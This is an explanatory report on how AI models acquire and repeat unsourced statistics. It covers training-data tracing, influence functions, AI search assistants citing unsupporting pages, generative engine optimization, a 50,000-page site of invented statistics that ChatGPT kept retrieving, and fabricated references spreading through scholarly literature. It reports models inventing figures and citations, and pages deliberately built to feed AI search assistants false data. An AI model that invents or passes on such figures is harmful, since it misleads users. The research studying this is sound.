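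OLMoTrace should work less well for a figure in a short, ordinary phrase, which the second step may discard. It also rejects any stretch of text with a full stop in the middle, which could cut a figure such as 16.9% in two, though Liu and colleagues don't discuss this. Rewording is a bigger problem. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace beat a rival method on very short pieces but fell far behind on longer ones, because each new name broke up the matching text. A journalist who rewrites a press release breaks up the match in much the same way.

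A match between a model's answer and a training document proves that the model had the chance to learn those words from that document. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer or supports it. If a thorough search of the complete training data finds no version of a claim, that is good evidence of fabrication, but it is not conclusive, because a text can imply a figure without stating it. For example, a document may give two totals from which a reader can work out a percentage.

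### Estimating which documents shaped an answer

To show that a document mattered, one would have to know whether the model would have given the same answer without it. A developer could delete the document and train the model again, but doing this for every document would take billions of training runs. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula, which in simplified notation is:

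influence of document d on answer a = g(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

Here g(d) is the gradient for the document, a list of how much the loss on that document changes as each weight changes, and g(a) is the same list for the answer. Training on the document adjusts the weights according to g(d), so if the two lists point in similar directions, it also makes the answer more probable. H describes how the loss curves around the model's final weights, and dividing by it corrects for the fact that the same size of adjustment affects the loss more in some directions than in others.

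The formula assumes that training has reached a point of lowest loss, which it rarely does. The true effect of removing one document also depends on chance factors in training, such as the order of the texts. Copied statistics pose a further problem because the formula considers one document at a time. Removing one of the 348 documents that repeat the biodiversity figure would change very little, so each could get a low score even if together they taught the model the claim.

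Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied a method of this kind, TrackStar, to a model with 8 billion weights and all 365 million passages in its pretraining text. For 5,415 simple facts, such as which country a college is in, they compared it with BM25, a standard keyword search:

| | TrackStar | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
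| Facts for which the top ten passages included one stating the fact | 51.5% | 84.5% |
| Average rise in the correct answer's probability after one more training step on a top-ten passage | 2.11 points | 0.83 points |

Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to produce it. The second comparison somewhat favours TrackStar, because TrackStar selects passages by their gradients and a training step follows the gradient. That comparison also measures how a passage would change the finished model, not what the passage did during the original training. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that keyword search works better on some benchmarks and gradient methods on others.

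TrackStar also found fewer passages that stated a fact when the fact was extremely common. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned such facts so early that text about them hardly affects the finished weights. If so, the method could miss the sources of the statistics that people have copied most.

The same researchers searched for passages that had influenced the model's wrong answers to 1,592 questions. For 28.5% of the answers, influential passages stated the answer the model gave. Many of these answers were actually correct, as when the model called Ricky Gervais an actor and the answer key had "comedian". Far more of the influential passages matched only part of the question or answer, such as a person's first name. This suggests that the model was often guessing from partial information, although the questions were about people and places, not statistics.

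Sindlinger and colleagues checked influence methods by removing text and retraining. They trained small models, similar to GPT-2, on Wikipedia. For each fact a model had learned, they deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both parts of it, such as Paris and France. For rarer names, they also deleted sentences that mentioned only one part. The original model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts its text supported. The retrained model missed 261 of those but got about 400 right. The filter may have missed some supporting sentences, and a model can also use related facts to pick the right answer from a list. Either way, a document that states a claim may not be the reason a model makes it.

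The researchers then applied three influence methods to the facts that the retrained model had lost. Even with the best method, at most 26% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact. With one method, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one half, such as Paris without France. An influence method might similarly trace Claude's 27% to general pages about poetry that contain no percentage. These results come from single training runs of small models, and Chang and colleagues found that influential passages were more likely to state the fact in larger models. But *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) still describes finding the most influential training data as an open problem.

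### Testing one figure

These tools could be combined to test Claude's claim that poetry boosts memory by 27%. A tester would first ask Claude the question a few dozen times, with web search off and in a new conversation each time so that Claude can't copy its earlier answers. The wording should vary and never mention 27%. Some questions should name Illingworth and Jack's paper and others ask only about poetry and memory, in case the number came from somewhere else.

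If the answers are 27%, 15% and 40%, Claude is probably guessing, as DeepSeek-V3 was when it gave Kalai and colleagues three different birthdays for the same person. If 27% keeps coming back, inheritance becomes more likely. How much more likely depends on how often each kind of figure is stable:

odds of inheritance after the test = odds before × P(stable if inherited) / P(stable if fabricated)

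Suppose that 80% of inherited figures and 20% of fabricated ones are stable. These rates are invented, because none of the studies here measured them for statistics. A stable answer would then multiply the odds that the figure was inherited by four. If the tester first considered the two explanations equally likely, the chance of inheritance would rise from 50% to 80%. If only one false figure in five is inherited, it would rise from 20% to 50%.

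Fabricated answers can be stable. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors in which a model gave the same wrong answer in its standard response and in all 15 random attempts. Larger models made far fewer errors that changed between attempts, but about as many stable errors, or slightly more. The researchers do not know why, though they mention misconceptions in the training data as a possible cause.

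One of their results suggests that popular misconceptions are not the main cause of stable errors. Of the questions on which one Qwen model made a stable error, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. If most stable errors came from claims common on the web, the two models should have shared more of them, unless the larger one knew more of the right answers. Asking models from other developers the same question is therefore a useful check. If several of them independently answer 27%, that is better evidence of a common source than one model's consistency.

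A model can also learn a falsehood from its own output. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six open models on factual questions with reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that makes rewarded outputs more likely. The reward depended only on the final answer. If a model's reasoning placed Mount Everest in Arizona and then corrected the mistake, and the final answer was right, the training reinforced the whole output, including the false claim.

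The researchers turned such false statements into multiple-choice questions and tracked how often the models later chose them. The rate rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points for false statements about questions not in the training data. Models retained the statements they had retracted almost as well as the others. The effect is small, and choosing a false answer from a list is not the same as writing it unprompted. Still, the result means that a stable figure may have no human source. The model may have invented it and then trained on it, which makes it hard to classify as inherited or fabricated.

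A model can also give a consistent figure out of habit, without having inherited it. The financial models in Li and Liu's experiment kept giving the same invented sums for different companies, and a preference for small digits could make independent guesses agree slightly more often. Answers that vary don't rule out inheritance either. After training on posts about 183 arsonists, the models in the bushfire experiment sometimes repeated the claim about arrests with a different number.

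Next, the tester would search for the claim, combining words such as "poetry", "poems" and "verse" with "memory" and "recall", and writing the figure as "27%", "27 percent", "27 per cent" and "twenty-seven percent". The tester would also search without the number, in case the claim circulates with several different ones, and then read the results. A page from before the model's training that says poetry improves memory by 27% would make inheritance likely. A page that says 27% of the people in a poetry workshop had memory problems would instead suggest an altered figure.

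Finally, the tester checks whether the figure has an original source, which is a separate question from where Claude got it. If an experiment did find a gain of 27%, the figure has a source, and Claude's mistake was to credit the wrong paper. If many pages repeat the figure but none leads to a measurement, Claude probably inherited it.

The search stage fails for Claude because its training data is not public. A tester can still search public web collections, and a match there would be useful because Claude may well have trained on the same page. Finding nothing would be much weaker evidence, since the claim could be in a book, a licensed archive or post-training data that no outsider can search. For the same reason, Hu and colleagues could not measure how often the competing associations appeared in the training data of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, so they could not confirm that frequency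 caused the errors. Liu and colleagues point out that their system would work for any model whose provider has its complete training data, so Anthropic could in principle run this search on Claude.

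## How AI search assistants pick up figures from web pages

An assistant with web search switched on can copy a figure from a page it has just opened and link to that page, instead of remembering the figure or making one up. But the page may only repeat the figure from elsewhere, and then the answer becomes one more text in a citation chain.

### From a question to a cited number

Suppose that somebody asks what percentage of salespeople give up after one follow-up. Commercial assistants keep their exact designs private, but Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, and Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, describe the process in similar terms:

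1. The system determines whether to search at all. If it does not search, any figure in the answer comes from the weights.
2. A language model rewrites the question as one or more search queries, such as "sales follow-up statistics".
3. A search engine returns candidate pages.
4. A ranking program puts the candidates in order, and only the top few go to the model that writes the answer.
5. That model picks out the figure, writes a sentence around it and attaches a citation.

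An assistant could check the figure at several of these points. It could rewrite the query to search for the survey behind the number instead of the number itself. The ranking program could favour pages that report a measurement over pages that repeat one. Before writing the answer, the model could open the page's reference for the figure, and leave the figure out if there is no reference.

Neither description includes any of these checks as a regular step. Each stage selects text that answers the question, and a page that repeats a figure answers it as well as the original survey, often in plainer words. Martinez reviewed 45 studies of how assistants use and cite sources, and reports that relevance to the question and position in the ranking affect citations most reliably. In one of those studies, models that read conflicting documents relied more on how directly each one addressed the question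 than on signs of credibility that people look for, such as scientific references.

The citation also doesn't prove that the figure came from the cited page, because the model may have learned it in training. Martinez notes that assistants sometimes cite a page without using it, or paraphrase a page without citing it.

Asking an AI search assistant the same question again does little to verify a figure. Martinez describes a 45-day study, based on a small set of Swiss queries, in which the overlap between the lists of cited sources from day to day was about 0.34 to 0.42, where 1 means identical lists. Someone who asks twice may get the same number with two different links and take the second as independent confirmation. In the same study, ChatGPT did not search the web in 57.8% of its runs.

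### The salespeople who give up

The most direct study of cited statistics is *Zombie Stats* (Grenfell, 2026), from Trakkr, a company that sells software for tracking and improving how AI assistants present a brand. Trakkr asked ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini, Claude and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above Google's search results) 200 questions that call for a number. It then traced 1,285 of the cited statistics from page to page, and fewer than half led to a study with the same finding.

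All five assistants stated that 44% of salespeople give up after one follow-up attempt. Trakkr could not find a study behind it.

Following links to the end is the right way to test for a sourceless statistic, and few researchers have the patience to do it. But Trakkr chose the questions, and it has an interest in the result because worried companies are more likely to buy its software. If it counted each assistant's answer separately, it could have counted a popular figure such as the 44% five times. The statistics that failed the test are also not all sourceless. Some links may end at a page without a reference, while others may lead to a real study with a different result, which means the figure was altered. The share of sourceless statistics is therefore probably smaller than the share that failed.

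The 44% figure may come from a passage that Quotewise, a quotation website, attributes to the American author Jack Canfield. The passage credits Herbert True, a marketing specialist at Notre Dame University, with finding that 44% of salespeople quit after the first call, 24% after the second, 14% after the third and 12% after the fourth.

If the figure did start there, its meaning has changed from giving up after the first call to giving up after the first follow-up. Somebody who gives up after one follow-up has made two calls, and True's number for those people is 24%. Saleslion's *What proportion of salespeople never make it to the second follow-up call?* attributes the 44% to "research" and applies it to follow-up calls. Its title is almost word for word what a person might type into an assistant, so a system that ranks pages by relevance could easily put it near the top.

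Business News Daily gives different figures. It says a Dartnell Corp study found that 48% of salespeople quit after the first contact, 24% after the second and 12% after the third. Each figure is exactly half the one before, which is suspiciously neat for a survey.

The same passages give different figures for when sales happen. True says 60% of sales come after the fourth call, while a figure credited to the National Sales Executives Association puts 80% of them between the fifth and twelfth contacts. In 2014, VentureBeat's *These incredible sales stats everyone cites are actually completely false* traced popular sales figures to a study that does not exist. SMEI's *Sales Statistics* objected that the association was real, because SMEI used to have that name, but this does not show that the association ever did the study.

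True may still have surveyed some salespeople, but an assistant that searched for the study instead of the number could have found these contradictions and warned the user.

Publishing a correction may not be enough to change models' answers. In August 2026 the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) reported that several models gave misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online, before and after Full Fact had written about them.

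### Whether the cited page supports the answer

Most researchers have traced claims only as far as the page an answer cites. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches on Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected the 7,583 AI Overviews that appeared. A language model split the overviews into small factual claims and compared each claim with the text of all the pages its overview cited. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with one another on 1.4%.

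Two people checked 100 of the language model's verdicts and agreed with 98, so the model seems to have been fairly accurate about the text it was given. A bigger problem is that the researchers did not collect pages from social media and video sites, and more than half of the apparently unsupported claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the rate of unsupported claims would fall to about 5.3%.

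In the climate category, fewer than half of the claims appeared to have support, mostly because of weather searches. Google takes temperatures and wind speeds from live data, and the cited weather pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them, so a correct number could look invented. Xu and colleagues therefore treat their result as an upper limit on real errors.

The method can also be too lenient. One overview gave 10:30 p.m. as the expected end of the 2026 Oscars ceremony. The pages it cited gave that time only for the 2025 ceremony, along with a typical length of three and a half hours. Xu and colleagues' scheme labels this "vague" support and counts it as consistent. A reader tracing the time to its source would probably call it an altered figure, or at best an unlabeled estimate.

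For sourceless statistics, the main limitation is that the audit did not check where the cited pages got their claims. An answer that gives the 44% figure and cites Saleslion would count as fully supported. An assistant can copy a page accurately and still repeat a number that nobody measured, so Xu and colleagues' one-in-nine figure doesn't conflict with Trakkr's finding that more than half of the statistics failed.

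A second audit found much weaker support. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements with a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview told the parent to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

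The gap between the two audits is too large for the subject of health to explain. In Xu and colleagues' data, health had the highest rate of support of any category, at 94.8%, though from only 74 overviews. The questions in the two audits were very different. Agnoli and colleagues used long, conversational questions, averaging 44 words, from a benchmark for medical chatbots, while Xu and colleagues used popular searches, about half of them on sport. The definitions of support also differed. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the overview, whereas Agnoli and colleagues looked for it in the pages attached to each statement.

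Agnoli and colleagues' software was also stricter than human judges. The two disagreed on 19 of 100 statements, and in 16 of those the humans had found support where the software had not. The 56.7% figure includes a correction for such mistakes, but it remains fairly uncertain because the correction is based on only 100 statements.

Better sources would not necessarily solve the problem. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited websites had little to do with whether they supported the claims. Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how well the citations supported an overview and how accurate it was by doctors' standards. A statement can be correct or incorrect whether or not its citation supports it.

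### Why websites publish figures

Website owners want assistants to cite their pages, and many believe that including statistics helps. The main evidence for this is *GEO*, in which Aggarwal and colleagues coined the term "generative engine optimization" for editing pages to make them more prominent in AI answers.

For each search query, they gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results and had it write an answer with citations. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways, and generated the answer again. One of the nine, called Statistics Addition, replaced general discussion with numbers wherever possible. Their main measure of a page's visibility was:

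visibility = Σ (words in a sentence citing the page × e^(−position of the sentence / number of sentences)) / total words in the answer

The exponential gives more weight to earlier sentences. In an answer with five equally long sentences, the first counts about 2.2 times as much as the last. The researchers scaled the five pages' scores to add up to 100.

Without any changes, the chosen page scored an average of 19.3. Adding statistics raised this to 25.2, a relative gain of 31%, and adding quotations raised it to 27.2, a gain of 41%. In a smaller test on Perplexity, adding statistics raised the same score by only 9%, but it raised a second score by 37%. For the second score, a language model judged matters such as how much the page had influenced the answer.

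In their experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues did not require the added statistics to be true. For the question of whether robots should replace humans in the workforce, the rewriting model added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade" to a page, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. They present this as one of several examples in which visibility rose without "any substantial new information", but the 70% increase is new information. Unless the number appeared elsewhere on the page, the model probably made it up, and the result still counted as an improvement.

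Later research supports a narrower conclusion. Martinez points out that all five pages were already in front of the model, so the experiment measured what happens after retrieval and not whether an assistant would find the page. The chance that an assistant cites a page is a product of three probabilities:

P(cited) = P(assistant searches) × P(page retrieved, given a search) × P(page cited, given retrieval)

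Rewriting a page can make an assistant more likely to cite it after retrieval but less likely to retrieve it at all. In an invented example, if a rewrite made citation after retrieval 30% likelier but retrieval 30% less likely, the overall chance of citation would fall by 9%, because 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91. Martinez reports a real effect of this kind in SAGEO Arena, a test with 171,003 documents that included the search and ranking stages. Optimising only the main text of pages reduced their final citations by about 6%.

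*C-SEO Bench* (2025) tested rewriting methods on product recommendations and on questions about news, debates and general web topics. Martinez reports that only three of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a significant improvement, and none of those were in question answering. The gains also shrank as more competitors used the same methods. Aggarwal and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they added statistics to all five pages at once. The page that Google ranked fifth gained 97.9% in visibility, while the top page lost 20.6%.

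Some later work is more favourable. According to Martinez, experiments including *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) found benefits from several easily extracted features, a group that includes statistics, definitions and references. Martinez rates the support for such features as moderate to strong, provided the content is true, properly attributed and suited to the question. So in some settings, a number probably helps a page that the assistant has already retrieved. None of the 45 studies shows a stable, lasting effect on whether assistants find a page.

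Marketing advice has been less cautious, and the numbers from *GEO* have changed as they were copied. *Algorithmic Trust and Compliance* (2026), a paper about the visibility of British gambling brands, cites *GEO* for gains of 40% from citing sources, 37% from adding statistics and 22% from adding quotations, and presents them as a ranking of methods from a single experiment. In the main results of *GEO*, the gains are 27%, 31% and 41%, which reverses the ranking.

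All three misplaced numbers appear in *GEO*. The 40% is the headline maximum, which rounds the result for quotations. The 37% is the gain from statistics on Perplexity as judged by the language model, and the 22% is the gain from quotations on Perplexity as measured by the word-based score. The gambling paper also lists Muralidhar and Nagar as co-authors of *GEO*, which they did not write. A reader who checked only that the cited study exists and contains these three percentages would find nothing wrong.

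The original is not entirely consistent either. Its text reports a gain of 30% to 40% from adding source citations, statistics and quotations, but its table shows only 27% for source citations.

### Fifty thousand invented pages

Metehan Yesilyurt followed the advice using only false statistics. In *Publish stats, get cited*, Yesilyurt (2026) describes buying a new web domain, stateglobe.com, in the spring and using GPT-4.1 to generate 50,000 pages of statistics in one day, for about $30. The pages offered figures on online marketing, e-commerce and web technology for 200 countries. The idea came partly from an August 2025 study by the marketing company Seer Interactive. In June 2026 Yesilyurt joined Peec AI, which sells tools for tracking a company's visibility in AI answers, and published the results on its blog in October.

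Google indexed almost the whole site within a week, but the site nearly vanished from Google's results after two search updates. ChatGPT kept opening its pages. In the 30 days before the post, the site received about 72,000 requests labelled ChatGPT-User, the name ChatGPT's software gives when it opens a page to answer a user's question. Over seven months, the site recorded more than 10,000 visits from ChatGPT. More than 330 other websites linked to it, including those of Shopify, DHL and Bluehost, and Yesilyurt reports that the invented numbers ended up in an academic paper and in a bank's investment research.

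These counts measure different things. A request shows that a program opened a page, not that the answer used or cited it. Any program can also identify itself as ChatGPT-User. In June 2026, Forrester examined visits to another new website and found that most of the supposed assistants were impostors (*81.8% Of My 'AI Assistant' Traffic Was Fake*, 2026). If the same share of Yesilyurt's requests were fake, about 13,000 would be genuine. One website's share of fake traffic is a poor guide to another's, so this figure only illustrates how far the count could fall.

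Some genuine requests may have come from people in the marketing industry who were testing the site, since Yesilyurt discussed the experiment publicly while it was running. Likewise, some of the 330 websites may have linked to StateGlobe to discuss the experiment, not to use its numbers. Yesilyurt also uses Peec's software to track ChatGPT's answers to selected prompts. StateGlobe ranked second for visibility on those prompts, behind the data company Statista, but this is weak evidence about prompts that Yesilyurt did not select.

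The site also had no comparison site, so its success could come from its large number of pages, or from how closely they match narrow questions that few other pages address. For example, only one page may seem to answer a question about e-commerce in a small country. To test whether invented figures attract citations, someone could publish matched pages with real figures, invented figures and no figures, and see which ones ChatGPT cites.

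Some conclusions don't depend on the exact counts. Yesilyurt never checked a single number, and the pages cost well under a cent each, so publishing wrong figures now costs much less than publishing a real survey. Google's treatment of the site shows that a search engine can bury such pages, although Yesilyurt's post gives no sign that Google checked the figures. A filter in one search engine doesn't protect an assistant that finds pages in another way. According to Yesilyurt, ChatGPT uses other search sources and its own store of pages, which may be why StateGlobe kept appearing there.

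The academic paper and the bank's research matter more than the traffic, because someone who finds one of Yesilyurt's figures in either can cite a respectable source without visiting StateGlobe. An AI assistant that favors established publishers could then cite the bank for a number that GPT-4.1 made up.

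## What happens when model-written figures return to the training data

An invented figure can reach a later model's training text only if somebody publishes it. Yesilyurt did so on purpose with StateGlobe, but most people who publish one probably do it by accident. Invented statistics are hard to count because they look like any other number. Invented references are easier to count because readers can check whether a cited paper exists, so they provide the best evidence that fabricated material enters the permanent record. Applying this evidence to figures assumes that people who paste in a model's references without checking them do the same with its numbers.

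### Papers that do not exist

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for works that do not exist. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, three sites where researchers post work before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles. The search had four steps:

1. Software looked up each title in two large indexes of scholarly work and found 95.1% of them.
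2. A language model removed entries that were probably not academic works, which left 2.33% of the references unmatched.
3. The researchers cleaned up titles that the software had misread and searched again, which left 1.54%.
4. They looked for the rest in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if Google Scholar had a matching record, or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.

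Some real works fail all four steps, so Zhao and colleagues did not label any single reference as invented. The share of unmatched references was fairly steady until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and they attributed the later rise above that level to language models. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law.

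The headline estimate is 146,932 invented references in 2025, though "about 150,000" would better reflect its precision. The data end in August, and the researchers assumed the trend would continue until December. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they examined a 10% sample and, judging by the sizes involved, scaled up the result. The number for all of science is probably higher, because the four collections hold only part of the literature.

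The evidence that language models caused the rise in invented references is circumstantial but strong. These references were more common in arXiv subfields, and in individual papers, whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing. Most of the affected papers contained only a few, which is consistent with writers accepting a model's suggestions without checking each one.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication, and 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. That percentage may be somewhat too high if some of the unmatched references were real works, which an editor would have no reason to remove.

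Journals may stop many fake references before publication. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes an analysis by *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software to publishers. The software ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked, and the journalists checked the top 100 by hand. Of those, 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist. At a rate of 65 in about 4,000, more than 110,000 of the year's roughly seven million scholarly publications would have the same problem. But the software flags about ten times as many references in manuscripts that publishers are still considering as in published work. One journal editor, Alison Johnston, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references.

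The two accounts are compatible because the 85.3% covers only preprints that a journal later published and excludes those that editors rejected. Rejection may make little difference to training data anyway, because the preprint can stay online with its invented references.

*The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026) reports a much higher figure, mostly because it counts real papers whose details were garbled. It checked 5,514 citations in 50 survey papers on language models and generative AI, and classed 939 of them (17.0%) as "phantoms" that led to no identifiable work. By the paper's own breakdown, 737 of these were real papers whose details became garbled when software extracted the text from a PDF. Another 154 had a digital identifier that led nowhere, and in at least 33 of those the software had apparently cut the identifier short. Only 48, or 0.9% of all the citations, looked like pure inventions.

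İlter found no clear trend between September 2024 and January 2026, and interprets this as an equilibrium between fast AI writing and reviewers' limited capacity to check it. Extraction errors are a simpler explanation, since they would also produce a flat line. The paper also puts the 17% from its title into a formula for how quickly a literature loses its verifiable citations, and finds that half are gone after 3.7 generations of papers. With 0.9%, the rate of invented citations, the same formula gives about 79 generations. Someone who remembers only the title will overestimate that rate almost twentyfold.

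### A paper with a life of its own

Ben Williamson, who co-directs a research centre at the University of Edinburgh, noticed that other researchers were citing an article he had never written. He traced the citations through Google Scholar and found a growing number of papers that treated the article as a real source, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026). Williamson said the paper had taken on a "life of its own", according to University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026).

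In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay reports that what appears to be the same reference, credited to Williamson and Piattoeva, had 43 citations in Google Scholar at the time. The reference looked plausible because Williamson and Piattoeva had published together on related topics in 2019 and 2020. Tay points out that ghost references existed before language models, so a person may have made the first mistake.

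Simkin and Roychowdhury found 78 identical misprints in physics papers and could infer that most of the writers had copied one another. That inference is weaker for the 43 papers, because a model can give the same invented reference to many people who ask similar questions. The reference in some of these papers may have come from a chatbot rather than from another paper.

The case also exposes a gap in Zhao and colleagues' method. Its last step accepts a title as real if several papers have cited it, so an invented reference would pass once enough papers had repeated it. Zhao and colleagues did find a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no publication and exist only because other papers cite them.

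### KPMG's withdrawn report

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience*, a report on customer service and AI agents. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that five of KPMG's 45 citations were accurate. Another 28 had errors in the title or other details but seemed to refer to a real source, and 12 were too vague to trace. About half of the cited claims appeared to be false or misattributed. One case study described AI agents at a Japanese railway company and cited a 2019 press release that does not mention AI.

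GPTZero sells software that detects AI writing and invented citations, so it benefits from finding them. But it published its verdict on every citation, along with the closest match it could find, so readers can check them. KPMG withdrew the report after UBS, the NHS and others said its claims about them were made up, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*.

The report also stated that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority, citing "KPMG research". KPMG's survey of chief executives, published the same month, put the figure at 71%, up from 64% the year before. GPTZero acknowledges that there may be an innocent explanation, such as a different KPMG survey. Until someone finds such a survey, the 55% figure has no known source, whether a model invented it or a person miscopied it.

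News stories about the report repeated its claims, including the 55% figure, and GPTZero shows ChatGPT and Gemini citing the report in their answers. Withdrawing the report does not remove these copies. A later model could learn the 55% figure from articles that credit KPMG but don't mention that it has taken the report down.

These cases show that invented claims reach the kinds of text that developers train models on. None of them traces a claim from one model's answer, through a published page, into another model's weights.

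### How much of the web models write

Language models wrote or substantially edited about a tenth of English-language web pages, and about a third of recent ones, according to the best current estimate, from the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sampled 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 web snapshots made by Common Crawl, a public archive that developers often use for training text. A detection program called Open Pangram scored each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI). In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages scored at least 0.2, the threshold for meaningful signs of AI writing or editing.

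Many of the other pages are older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after its release, 35% showed signs of AI. Pew Research Center notes in its description of the method that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date. The 35% is therefore based on at most about 1,500 pages, and dated pages may differ from the rest of the web.

The detector makes mistakes. It flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, when people must have written nearly all pages. A more accurate commercial version agreed with it on 96% of pages, but two detectors would often agree anyway when most pages are plainly human-written. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for this, was 0.61, where 1 means perfect agreement.

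Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, also found 35%, for websites newly published by mid-2025. They sampled a different archive, the Internet Archive, but used the commercial version of the same company's detector, so a flaw in both versions would affect both results. The two figures also describe different things a year apart, so the exact match is partly luck.

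The amount of AI text in a training set depends on which pages the developer selects. In samples from 2026, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on about 9% of .com pages but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

More AI text does not necessarily mean more false text. Dolezal and colleagues used a language model to pick out up to five checkable claims, including statistics, from each of a set of websites, and paid 50 people to look for evidence. The share of claims that the evidence contradicted was slightly lower in months with more AI text, but not by a statistically significant amount.

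We can learn little about sourceless statistics from this result, because checkers could answer that there was not enough evidence, and that answer did not count as an error. Someone who checked "poetry boosts memory by 27%" would find nothing to contradict it and would probably choose that answer. The test could also easily have missed a moderate rise in errors, since fifty people checked five articles each across 33 monthly samples, which is fewer than eight articles a month.

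Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were. Loss of variety like this is the main concern in research on models trained on model-written text.

### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a series of models, each on text written by the one before. The later models lost rare content first and their output became narrower, which is called model collapse. Sampling is part of the reason. If one sentence in 10,000 mentions a certain disease, a model that writes 5,000 sentences may never mention it. If it doesn't, the next model can't learn about the disease from those sentences.

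Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that collapse depends on discarding the old text. When each generation trained on the original human text plus everything written since, the models did not collapse. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes the general finding that adding model-written text to retained human text can keep the error from growing indefinitely.

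Researchers still disagree about how serious the danger is. *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a proof that even 0.1% of synthetic text can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. It also cites researchers who think many catastrophic scenarios rely on unrealistic training setups. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because "collapse" can mean either that a model stops benefiting from extra data or that models get worse with each generation.

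In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) analysed simple statistical models and found that forgetting is slow when each generation has many samples to learn from. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) argues for studying conditions closer to practice, with at most half of the text synthetic and only one to three rounds of training.

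### Whether the facts survive

Much of this research measures how well a model predicts human text, which is a poor guide to whether its statements are true. *SynthSentry* (2026) describes earlier work in which models stayed fluent under repeated training but became less accurate. That would be especially bad for readers, who would get well-written answers with wrong facts in them.

*Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) trained each generation of a model on the previous generation's answers to biomedical questions, and compared these models with one trained on the original human answers every time. With repeated training on model answers, the share of answers supported by the accompanying text fell, and the diseases and chemicals named in the answers matched those in the reference answers less closely.

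Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, ran a more controlled test with facts that no model could already know. Le invented 2,000 people and assigned each to one of 50 cities. The training text mentioned 200 of these people very often, 800 a few times and the other 1,000 about once. Le then trained OPT-125m, a small language model, for ten generations on a mixture of fresh text about these people and text written by the previous generation. Each generation started from the original pretrained weights in one version of the experiment and from the previous generation's weights in the other.

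| Fresh text in each generation | Correct cities, restarting each time | Correct cities, continuing from the last model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 36% |
| 30% | 19% | 65% |
| 50% | 32% | 81% |

A series trained only on fresh text scored 55%, and guessing would score 2%. The models that continued from earlier weights could beat 55% because they added new facts to those they had already learned. The models that restarted scored much lower than 55%, although nothing in the fresh text was false. Le's test always counted the city the model rated most likely as its answer, so forgotten facts were scored as wrong answers.

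The losses were uneven, and when models restarted each time, their accuracy on the 200 most-mentioned people barely fell over ten generations. Statistics probably follow the same pattern, in which case repeated training would favour the wrong ones. A figure copied on hundreds of pages, such as the 80% for biodiversity, should survive, while a measurement that appears in a single survey report should be among the first lost. Le did not test this, since the experiment included no widely repeated falsehoods and no numbers.

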